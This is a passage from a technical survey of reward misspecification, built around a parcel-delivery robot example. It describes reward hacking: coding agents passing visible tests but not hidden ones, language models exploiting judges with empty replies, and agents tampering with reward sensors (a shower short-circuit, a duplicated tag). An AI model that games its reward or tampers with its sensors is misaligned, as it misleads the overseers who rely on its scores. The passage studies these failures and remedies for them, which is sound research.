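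Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated, even where optimisation did harm. The parcel task shows that even a high correlation doesn't rule out such harm. If all six states are equally common, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.38. If only one vase in a hundred is broken, whatever the parcel's position, the correlation is 0.90. The same plan, which breaks the vase, is best for the proxy in both cases.

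In more recent measurements, stronger systems sometimes exploited proxies less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, and checked their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, although none eliminated it. One likely reason for the difference from Pan and colleagues' result is that their networks learned only from the proxy, while the coding agents could also read the specification, and stronger models were better at working out what the tests were for.

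Further training on a proxy reward can widen the gap between a model's performance on the proxy and on the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted a set of simple safety tasks into text and found that language models often earned a high visible reward while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective, even without training on the tasks. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened this gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompting the models to explore more did not solve the problem.

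*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of a single proxy. This can protect against a wrong choice of weights. But if every proxy in the set depends only on the tag readings, none can distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, and the half-spread bound applies to each.

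## Reward assigned to states with no counterpart in the task

In the parcel task, the proxy reward $0.5s + d$ gives 1.5 to the tag readings (1, 1), a meaningless state in Wand and Wang's sense. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that got these readings at every step would collect $1.5 + 1.35 + 1.215 + \dots = 15$, while the best real plan, "fast", earns 10.

The railway proxy of Cross and colleagues gave a wrong value to a real state, the crash. The value of (1, 1) can't be wrong in that sense, because the task fixes no right one. Suppose we change the formula to

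$$0.5s + d - k\,sd.$$

The extra term is 0 for all three real readings, so these rewards agree on the whole task whatever $k$ is, and data from ordinary deliveries could never determine $k$. At (1, 1) the reward is $1.5 - k$, which can be any number. The value 1.5 comes only from the designer's choice of a formula without a product term, and a lookup table filled in from experience would have no entry for (1, 1).

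How much this arbitrary number matters depends on how the reading could arise.

### Readings that cannot occur

If the readers work and there is only one parcel, no run produces (1, 1), so the robot never receives the 1.5. If the commuting condition also holds, a plan in the abstract system that starts from a real reading never reaches (1, 1) either, because each action $a$ takes a real reading $x = \alpha(c)$ to $U_a(x) = \alpha(T_a(c))$, which is also a real reading.

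This protection disappears if the planner uses a slightly wrong model of the transitions, as learned models often are. Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability $p$ of turning (1, 0) into (1, 1), where the reading then stays. The predicted value $V$ of waiting on the shelf satisfies

$$V = (1 - p)(0.5 + 0.9V) + 15p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.5 + 14.5p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

This exceeds 10 whenever $p > 1/11$. The planner would then leave the parcel on the shelf forever and actually collect 5. If (1, 1) earned 0 instead, the same modelling error would only make waiting look worse than it is.

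Checking whether the abstraction map is surjective reveals the problem, because no concrete state maps to (1, 1). A designer can then delete the reading or give it a low reward. As with causal models, (1, 1) can pass this check if the concrete system has a separate variable for each location. In that case the designer needs a reachability check, which finds the states a run can reach from the permitted starting states.

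### Readings that come from a faulty or manipulated sensor

Suppose the robot has a fourth action, "copy", which puts a duplicate of the parcel's tag at the dock. The parcel stays on the shelf, but the readings become (1, 1) and the proxy return is 15. With the vase intact, the true return is only 5, compared with 9 for "careful".

The earlier proof that (1, 1) has an empty cell was correct for a system without duplicate tags. Once the designer adds duplicate tags to the concrete system, the cell has members, and a reachability check finds a one-step route to it. So the check works only if the concrete system includes the readers and whatever can affect them.

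Even if (1, 1) is rejected as invalid, "copy" could still earn a higher proxy return than "careful". If "copy" also covered the shelf reader, the readings would be (0, 1), exactly as after a real delivery, and the proxy return would be 10.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, provide a general model of such errors. They add a *corruption function* $C_s$ to a Markov decision process, so that in state $s$ the agent (the program that learns and acts) observes

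$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $\dot R$ is the true reward. In a state without corruption, $C_s$ changes nothing. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Another is a real program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again while losing every race. The model treats broken sensors, deliberate tampering and badly written rewards in the same way, since each makes $\hat R$ differ from $\dot R$.

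They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true reward. Their impossibility result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with its mirror image:

1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Replace the true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1 - \dot R(s)$, and change the corruption function so that it cancels the replacement.
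2. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves in the same way.
3. If it collects a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in one environment, it collects $t - G$ in the other.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy collects a total reward of 90 and the worst collects 10, both in the original environment and in its mirror image. An agent that collects 70 in the original has a regret of 20 there, but it collects 30 in the mirror image and has a regret of 60. The two regrets always add up to 80, so the larger is at least 40, which is half the worst possible regret.

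Everitt and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the result allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. They therefore assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming that the observed reward is always within some $\varepsilon$ of the true one, but all their examples violate this, since a corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and a true reward of 0. The bounds on value loss require a reward that is nearly right in every state, so they don't apply here either.

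Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee low regret for an ordinary agent. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments with $n$ risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. The average regret per step can still be $1 - 1/n$, close to the worst possible, whether the agent maximises observed reward or uses it only as evidence about the true reward. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but that state is the worst in another environment of the class that produces the same observations.

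### Richer feedback and random choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every observation of the shower's reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while in another.

Suppose two states each have a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states corrupts observations. In both states, an agent with decoupled feedback gets a report of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The report must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), and more visits won't show which.

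In general, an agent can learn the true reward if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory known to be safe could meet this condition, and so could stories that describe many kinds of situation. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case because it gives the agent information mainly about nearby states.

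The guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. If the human evaluators of the parcel task also relied on the tag readers, a duplicate tag would mislead them all in the same way, and a majority vote would confirm the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling systematic misjudgements by people probably requires different assumptions.

*Quantilisation* needs no additional feedback. In its simple form, the agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the $|S|$ states qualify, as they do if high rewards are plentiful. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, so the expected true reward per step is at least

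$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1 - \delta)|S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits average regret to $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. Ordinary random exploration doesn't work as well because it chooses among actions, whereas a quantilising agent chooses among states. If 99 of 100 available actions lead to the shower, a random action usually leads there.

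Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
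| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation did much better on average, but results varied widely between runs because a single random choice could decide the outcome. With one goal tile, the same two tiles pass all three thresholds because ordinary tiles earned only 0.1. An even choice between those two would give 0.45. Puzzlingly, the measured averages are all lower, and the average with the highest threshold is only 0.05.

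Quantilisation depends on corrupt states being rare, so it offers little protection against an omission, which can make the reward wrong in a large share of states. The parcel proxy is wrong in half of the original six states, the three with a broken vase. With half the states corrupt, the regret bound would be 0.91 out of a possible 1 even if the task met the other assumptions. The bound also becomes much weaker when an agent has to travel between rewarding states instead of staying in one.

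Both remedies assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the signal about the state is also corrupt. This happens in the parcel task, where a duplicate tag changes the reward by changing the robot's only information about the parcel's location.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose a second parcel arrives on the shelf after the robot has delivered the first. Both readers work perfectly and output (1, 1), but none of the six concrete states contains two parcels. The designer never decided what abstract state this situation should have, so the intended map is undefined there. The proxy still assigns a reward based on the readings.

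That reward now affects behaviour. Leaving the second parcel on the shelf earns 1.5 per step, while taking it to the dock changes the readings to (0, 1) and earns 1, so the robot does best by never delivering the parcel.

This case violates *coverage*, the requirement that the concrete system include every condition the world can enter. Surjectivity and reachability don't test coverage, because both take the list of concrete states as given.

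| How (1, 1) arises | Criterion that can detect the problem | What the designer must already have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never does, except in a planner's faulty predictions | Surjectivity, or reachability if the state exists only formally | A correct list of the parcel's positions |
| The robot puts a duplicate tag at the dock | Reachability | A concrete system that includes the readers and ways to fool them |
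| A second parcel arrives | Coverage | A longer list of conditions to compare with |

If nobody has thought of a second parcel, there is no longer list, and no formal criterion detects the problem before it happens.

### Carrying a reward into a new model

Once the second parcel has arrived, a designer can add it to the model, but must still extend the old reward to the new states. This is an example of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an *ontological crisis*. An agent's goal refers to the states of one model of the world, or *ontology*, and the agent then adopts a better model in which those states may not exist. For instance, an agent with a goal defined by the movement of atoms might switch to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

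The proposed solution is to find a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and give each new state $x$ the utility of its old counterpart, $U(\phi(x))$. If the map is probabilistic, the new state gets the expected utility. In effect, $\phi$ is an abstraction map that the agent constructs after the fact.

To choose it, de Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and $\psi$ is a second map, from old states to new ones. The procedure looks for the pair of maps that minimises

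$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another and are 0 when they are the same. The first term compares predicting an action's result directly in the new model with translating the state into the old model, acting there and translating back. The second term does the same with the models swapped. The last two terms require the models to predict the same observations. So each model should be able to simulate the other, which makes the criterion an approximate form of bisimulation.

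The toy example is a corridor that an agent believes to have four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. A simple search found several locally best solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

- each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one;
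- the second and fourth cells map to the old second and third cells;
- the middle cell maps to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each.

The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the result would be less clear. The new second cell would be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nothing in the original task gave value to being halfway there.

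De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and requires both models to have the same sensors and actions. The parcel task shows two further limits. The criterion depends only on transitions and observations, so what anyone values has no effect on the search. If the new model adds the vase, a map that leaves out the vase still gets every tag reading right, and the transferred utility is the same whether the vase is whole or broken.

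The procedure fails if the new model adds a second parcel. The old model gives the readings (1, 1) probability 0 in every state, while the new one gives them probability 1 in the state with a parcel at each place. The divergence is then infinite for every $\phi$, so the criterion can't rank the maps, though this failure is easy to notice. Giving the old model a small chance of reader error would make the divergence finite, but the chosen map could depend on which error the designer assumed was most likely.

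### When a refined model splits a reward

Stuart Armstrong's 2020 work is about recognising that a reward has several reasonable extensions, rather than computing a single one. A follow-up, *Reward splintering for AI design*, uses happiness as an example. People could describe happiness by features that usually occur together, such as smiling, a sense of well-being and the absence of sadness. A reward for any one of these works as a reward for all of them until one occurs without the others, as when a miserable person smiles. The reward then no longer has a clear meaning, and Armstrong says it has *splintered*.

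The formal version starts with an old model, a refined model, and a map $q$ that sends some situations in the refined model to the old situations they correspond to. A new reward $R^*$ is a *refactoring* of the old reward $R$ if

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

wherever $q$ is defined. Elsewhere $R^*$ can take any value. The reward splinters if two *natural* refactorings differ substantially in the new situations.

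The second parcel splinters the parcel reward. These three rewards are the same whenever there is one parcel:

| Reward | One parcel on the shelf, one at the dock | Both at the dock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computed from the readings, $0.5s + d$ | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total over parcels (0.5 on the shelf, 1 at the dock) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average over parcels | 0.75 | 1 |

The total and the average both favour delivering the second parcel, while the reward computed from the readings favours leaving it on the shelf. A system that detected the disagreement could ask a person or act cautiously until someone resolved it, and Armstrong recommends both.

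This approach can sometimes reveal an omission. Suppose every vase was intact while the designer was writing the reward, so $q$ is undefined for situations with a broken one. The true reward and the proxy are then both refactorings of the old reward, but they disagree about broken vases. If the old data included broken vases that nobody penalised, however, $q$ covers those situations too, and only the proxy qualifies as a refactoring.

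The weak point is the word "natural". Without it, every reward would splinter in any new situation, because one can always add an arbitrary exception for that situation. Armstrong relies on simplicity to exclude such exceptions but doesn't specify how to measure it. Judged by simplicity, a reward that doesn't mention the vase may seem more natural than one that subtracts 2 for breaking it.

### Learned reward models and text that is not an answer

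A reward can also lose its meaning while the model stays the same, if it is applied to inputs unlike those used to develop it. This is a practical issue for the *reward models* that developers use to train language models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and it is usually trained on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It scores any text, including text that doesn't answer any prompt.

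In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models a question that asks for a one-word answer, and ranked every possible single-token reply by its score. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. Each model's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and the rankings cover all of these, including fragments of words and computer code, blank space and control characters. The rankings differed greatly between models, even between models from the same developer.

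Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much scores fall when a response doesn't belong to the prompt. They took responses from a public dataset and scored each with its own prompt and with four others chosen at random. For five reward models of about 8 billion parameters, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Between 88 and 99 percent of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the other four, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

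Reward models therefore usually penalise answers to the wrong question. But for the weakest of the five, about one response in eight scored at least as high with some wrong prompt as with the right one, and a program that searches for high scores would look for these exceptions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that swapping one wrong prompt for another changed a response's score about as much as changing the response did.

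The usual training method doesn't determine the size of the penalty, because its objective depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt leaves the objective unchanged but affects comparisons between prompts, much as $k$ affected only the reading (1, 1). In experiments with small reward models, three training methods produced models whose accuracy on real pairs of answers differed by less than one percentage point, but their average penalties for a wrong prompt ranged from 1.95 to about 2.8 standard deviations.

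In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report that leaving out the question affects a reward model much less than replacing it. They used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5 percent when the model was given the question and 66.1 percent when it wasn't, compared with 64.4 percent without any selection. Replacing the question changed the scores more, and altering the numbers in the question often changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether a text is consistent. That would fit the *Poolwise* results, since a wrong question contradicts the response and a missing one doesn't, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

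Some reward models are language models that judge whether a response agrees with a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that several judges accepted replies without any content as correct. Some models did this in up to about 80 percent of cases, and others almost never did. The researchers discovered the problem when a language model in training began to produce almost nothing but such replies. They added 20,000 examples of nearly empty replies, labelled as wrong, to the judge's training data, which reduced the error almost to zero, even for replies not among the examples. In effect, they extended the task to cover inputs for which it had not previously specified an answer.

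Nobody can label every kind of non-answer in advance, so an automatic warning would be useful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes one that serves as an approximate coverage check. It measures how far a response lies from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representation, adjusted for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay much farther away than normal ones and formed a separate group. Distance indicates only that a response is unusual, so the check could flag a good answer of an unfamiliar kind or miss a serious omission in a familiar-looking response.

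## Checking a reward model when the true objective is not written down

All of these criteria compare an abstraction with a concrete system and a class of queries. For human objectives, nobody can write the most important query as a formula. The evidence about it consists of people's judgments about particular situations and their own choices.

Testers can find some faults without any of this evidence. The cell for the reading (1, 1) is empty whatever anyone values, so testers can find that fault from a correct list of the parcel's positions. They can find mismatched transitions from a log of the readings. With the dock reader alone, a careful delivery produces the readings 0, 0 and 1, so 0 is followed first by 0 and then by 1. Since chance plays no part in this task, testers can prove from the log that the commuting condition fails, without a reward or a list of concrete states. In a task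 that involves chance, they would have to compare how often each reading follows different histories.

Leaving out the vase causes neither fault. To detect that omission, testers need to know something about what people value.

### One witness is enough

Suppose two concrete states share an abstract state and people prefer one of them. Every reward function on the abstract states gives both the same score, so none can match that preference. Such a pair is a *witness* to an omission. For example, a parcel at the dock beside an intact vase and a parcel at the dock beside a broken one form a witness, because both produce the readings (0, 1). Testers need to know only which state people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

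Equal scores alone don't prove that the abstraction has merged two outcomes. The reward $s + d$ gives 1 to both a parcel on the shelf and a parcel at the dock, although people prefer the dock. The readings of $s$ and $d$ differ between these outcomes, so the designer can fix the problem by changing a coefficient. Learned reward models usually take text or images as input and have no explicit abstraction map, so testers who find two equal scores may not know whether the model fails to distinguish the outcomes or distinguishes them but weights them wrongly.

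People also make mistakes, so a single judgement may be unreliable. If ten judges chose at random between two options, all ten would agree only once in 512 cases on average.

Failing to find a witness proves much less than finding one. In the six-state task, three comparisons are enough because each occupied cell contains one pair. But suppose the readings omit 20 more yes-or-no details. Each parcel position then covers $2^{20}$ concrete states, about a million. Testing the details one at a time takes only 20 comparisons per position, but it misses details that matter only in combination, such as an open window when it rains. Random sampling can find these combinations, but finding rare faults takes many samples. No finite set of comparisons covers details that nobody has listed. At best, testers can limit their claim to the conditions they have checked, much as local completeness limits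 a claim about a program to chosen inputs.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

A witness also indicates what to add to the description. Program verifiers have an established method of this kind, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). The aim is to prove that no run of a system reaches an error:

1. Merge concrete states into cells. Allow a step from one cell to another whenever at least one member of the first has a step to a member of the second. The abstract system then includes every concrete run, and usually some impossible ones.
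2. Search the abstract system for a path to an error. If there is none, the concrete system has no error either, and the search ends.
3. If there is a path, follow it in the concrete system. Start with the possible initial states in the first cell, find which states in the second cell they can reach, and so on. If some concrete states survive to the end, the error is real.
4. If none survive, the path was a false alarm. Find the cell where it broke off, and separate the states that the run could reach from those that could have continued along the path. Then return to step 2.

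For example, when the record contains only the dock reading, the search again raises the false alarm that one use of "careful" takes a parcel from the shelf to the dock. The run had reached "shelf", but only "robot" has a step to the dock. Separating these two states removes the false alarm.

In a system with finitely many states, the method always ends, because each split adds a cell. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest suitable refinement is NP-hard, so they used a faster method that may add more detail than necessary.

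The same cycle works for a reward if a person judges the outcomes. Here is one round for the parcel task, starting with both tag readers and the proxy reward:

1. **Plan.** The planner chooses "fast", which has a proxy return of 10.
2. **Compare.** Testers show a judge the result of this plan and the result of a careful delivery. Both have the readings (0, 1) and a score of 1, but the judge prefers the one with the intact vase.
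3. **Split.** The designer divides the dock cell by the condition of the vase. Now the commuting condition fails, since "careful" takes a parcel on the robot to either of two dock states. Splitting the robot cell fixes that but creates the same problem for the shelf. After a third split, the vase is part of every state.
4. **Change the reward.** The designer subtracts a penalty $k$ whenever the vase is broken.
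5. **Plan again.** "Fast" now earns $10 - 10k$ and "careful" earns 9, so the planner chooses "careful" if $k$ is greater than 0.1.

The witness shows that $k$ must be positive but not how large. With $k = 0.05$, the reward ranks the two outcomes correctly, but "fast" earns 9.5 and the robot still breaks the vase. The judge must therefore also compare whole plans, including how long they take. The new variable also creates another meaningless state, because the readings (1, 1) can now appear with the vase marked intact or broken.

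This procedure lacks an important guarantee of the original. In program verification, the abstract system includes every error the concrete system can make, so if a search of the abstract system finds no errors, the concrete system has none. A reward that omits the vase also omits the damage to it, so finding no witness may only mean that nobody made the right comparison. In program verification, the missing distinction can also be worked out from the concrete system, but here someone has to notice that the vase is what differs.

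### When the judge cannot see the difference

A judge who sees only the tag readings can't tell a fast delivery from a careful one at the dock, and so has no reason to prefer either. Judges, in effect, have their own abstraction maps. Comparing two situations reveals an omission only if the reward maps both to the same abstract state and the judge can tell them apart.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré propose treating such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened rather than of what actually happened.

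In their model, a person values a run by its *features*, such as whether the parcel arrived and whether the vase broke. The person's *ontology* gives the actual strength of each feature in each run, written $\lambda(\xi)$ for a run $\xi$. The person's *feature beliefs*, $\epsilon(o)$, are the strengths that they infer from an observation $o$. If $R$ lists the weights that the person puts on the features, then

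$$\text{actual value} = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad \text{rating} = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle,$$

where the brackets mean "multiply each strength by its weight and add up the results". Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and a broken vase costs 2, ignoring time. The pairs below give the strengths of "delivered" and "broken":

| What the judge observes | Actual features | Believed features | Rating |
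| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful delivery | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Fast delivery, vase out of view | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Fast delivery, vase in view | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 |

The ratings in the first two rows determine the weight on delivery but not the weight on breakage, $w$, so even a reward for breaking vases would fit them. Adding the last row gives $1 + w = -1$, so $w$ is −2. A program given the judge's beliefs can then calculate that the delivery with the vase out of view was worth −1, although the judge rated it 1.

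Lang and Forré give a similar example about code. An evaluator overlooks a security flaw in one program, and the ratings don't show whether flaws are good or bad. Adding a program in which the evaluator notices a flaw resolves this ambiguity, even though the original mistake remains.

In general, the ratings leave a set of possible errors in the inferred values,

$$\Lambda(\ker(\mathcal{E}) \cap \mathcal{V}).$$

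Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of weights considered possible, $\ker(\mathcal{E})$ contains the weights that would make every rating 0, and $\Lambda$ converts weights into values of runs. The ratings determine the value of every run if the features of each possible run are a weighted sum of the judge's feature beliefs for some observations. The judge's beliefs therefore don't need to be true, but they need to be varied enough, and the program needs a correct model of them. If the program wrongly modeled the judge in the last row as having only half noticed the damage, it would solve $1 + 0.5w = -1$ and get $w = -4$ instead of $-2$.

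Prior knowledge can replace some observations. In another of their examples, the aim is to write stories for a child who cares about four features. Ratings of four suitably chosen stories determine the weight the child gives each feature. Three ratings are enough if we already know that the child's weights on scariness and moral lessons are opposite.

### A belief model that covers the real one

Nobody has an exact list of the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different list would work. One belief model *covers* another if, for every set of weights in the second, the first has weights that give the same values to all runs and the same ratings to all observations. They prove that if a model covers the person's real one and the ratings leave no ambiguity in the covering model, any of its weights that fit the ratings give the correct value of every run.

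For example, suppose every run ends with a delivery. A program could use the features "delivered with the vase intact" and "delivered with the vase broken", with weights of 1 and −1. These features differ from the judge's but produce the same values and ratings. If some runs broke the vase without delivering the parcel, the program would need another feature.

A covering model is never less ambiguous than the real one, so adding features to be safe may require more ratings. Restricting the weights can reduce the ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a hand that can press a button in a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. It is already known that only pressing can earn a reward. The ratings leave some ambiguity if a program allows different rewards for mirror-image scenes, but none if it gives equal rewards to all scenes that differ only by a rotation or reflection.

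To find a covering model in practice, they suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, since researchers can already translate some of these linearly into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to future experiments. It also faces the same problem as before, because a model that cannot represent the vase does not cover a person who cares about it. A single feature called "goodness" would cover any person, but specifying how good each run is would require already knowing the answer.

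### What behaviour can reveal

People's actions are another source of evidence. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from observed behaviour. It requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their objective. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible:

$$P(a \mid c) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(c, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(c, a')}}.$$

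Here $Q(c, a)$ is the optimal value of action $a$ in state $c$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

Suppose a person with the true reward does the robot's job, with $\beta = 1$. When the parcel is on the shelf beside an intact vase, "careful" is worth 9, "wait" is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, and "fast" is worth −10. The person therefore chooses "careful" about 60 percent of the time and almost never chooses "fast". Beside a broken vase, the same person chooses "fast" about half the time. The readings are (1, 0) in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the readings cannot predict this difference. Behaviour can therefore also provide a witness, but only where the vase affects the choice. Once the person has picked up the parcel, they behave the same way whether or not the vase is broken.

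Some differences between rewards never affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under Boltzmann rationality, behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change:

- *Potential shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(c') - \Phi(c)$ to the reward for a step from $c$ to $c'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 2 at every step while the vase is broken is equivalent to a single penalty of 20 for breaking it.
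- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action without changing their expected value. It can also change the reward for an impossible step to any number at all.

Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the task where the person was observed. The same result holds for *maximum causal entropy*, a model in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. If people always act optimally, their behaviour can identify the best policies, provided they sometimes take each of the best actions, but it generally doesn't determine how the other policies compare.

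These differences can matter when the task changes. Suppose a fast delivery earns a one-time bonus of 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both versions of the penalty subtract 20 in total, so "fast" is best under either. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty of 2 per step totals 200 while the single penalty is still 20, so "fast" is best only under the single penalty. Someone who had observed behaviour only at $\gamma = 0.9$ could not have known which version the person had in mind.

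Changing what actions do causes a similar problem. In the original task, "fast" never reaches the dock with the vase intact, so the inferred reward for that step could be 100,000 and still fit the behaviour. If a new gripper saves one vase in a thousand, this reward adds 100 to the expected value of "fast". Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in transition probabilities or the discount factor can leave rewards that fit the behaviour but are as far apart as possible. They measure distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically.

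The proofs allow the reward to be any function of the old state, the action and the new state. If the reward could depend only on the new state, the gripper example would not work. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that their negative results may not hold when something is known about the form of the reward.

### A wrong model of the person

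Real people don't follow any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in the model are harmless, assuming unlimited data:

| Assumed model | The inferred best policies are right if | The inferred ranking of all policies is right if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour | the model is exactly right and people sometimes take each of the best actions | the task has one state and two actions, and the model is exactly right |
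| Boltzmann rationality | people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | the model is wrong about $\beta$ at most |
| Maximum causal entropy | the model is wrong about the weight on randomness at most, and in some other cases | the model is wrong about the weight on randomness at most |

The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to many kinds of human error if people only want to know the best policy. If they also need to know how bad the alternatives are, it is robust only to a wrong noise level.

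Inverse reinforcement learning is not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected small errors of these kinds to have small effects. Their later theorems show that, however small the error, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be closer than a distance of 0.5 to the true one, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. There is also evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which no single discount factor can describe.

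Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead. Suppose a person cares very little about the task, so that their reward is the true one multiplied by 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, this person and someone with exactly the opposite reward both take each action with a probability within 0.01 of one third, so a slight error in measuring the probabilities could reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to the task. They consider such cases unlikely, and suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size.

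A program could try to learn the model of the person together with the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that this approach always allows degenerate solutions if the program prefers the simplest overall explanation. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, evaluating its results carefully and combining it with other evidence.

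### Objectives as incomplete contracts

These methods assume that people already have a definite objective and that the task is to recover it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a written objective will always have gaps. They compare it with a contract, which would be complete only if it specified what to do in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long known that people can rarely write such a contract, because the parties can't foresee everything, extra clauses take time, and courts can't verify some facts. Even "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors in rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

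Economics suggests that a fixed salary can work better than performance pay when a task is only partly measurable. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, if nobody can measure damage to the vase in the parcel task, the designer can stop rewarding speed. If proxy rewards began only with the second step, "fast" and "careful" would both earn 9, and the robot would have no reason to prefer "fast".

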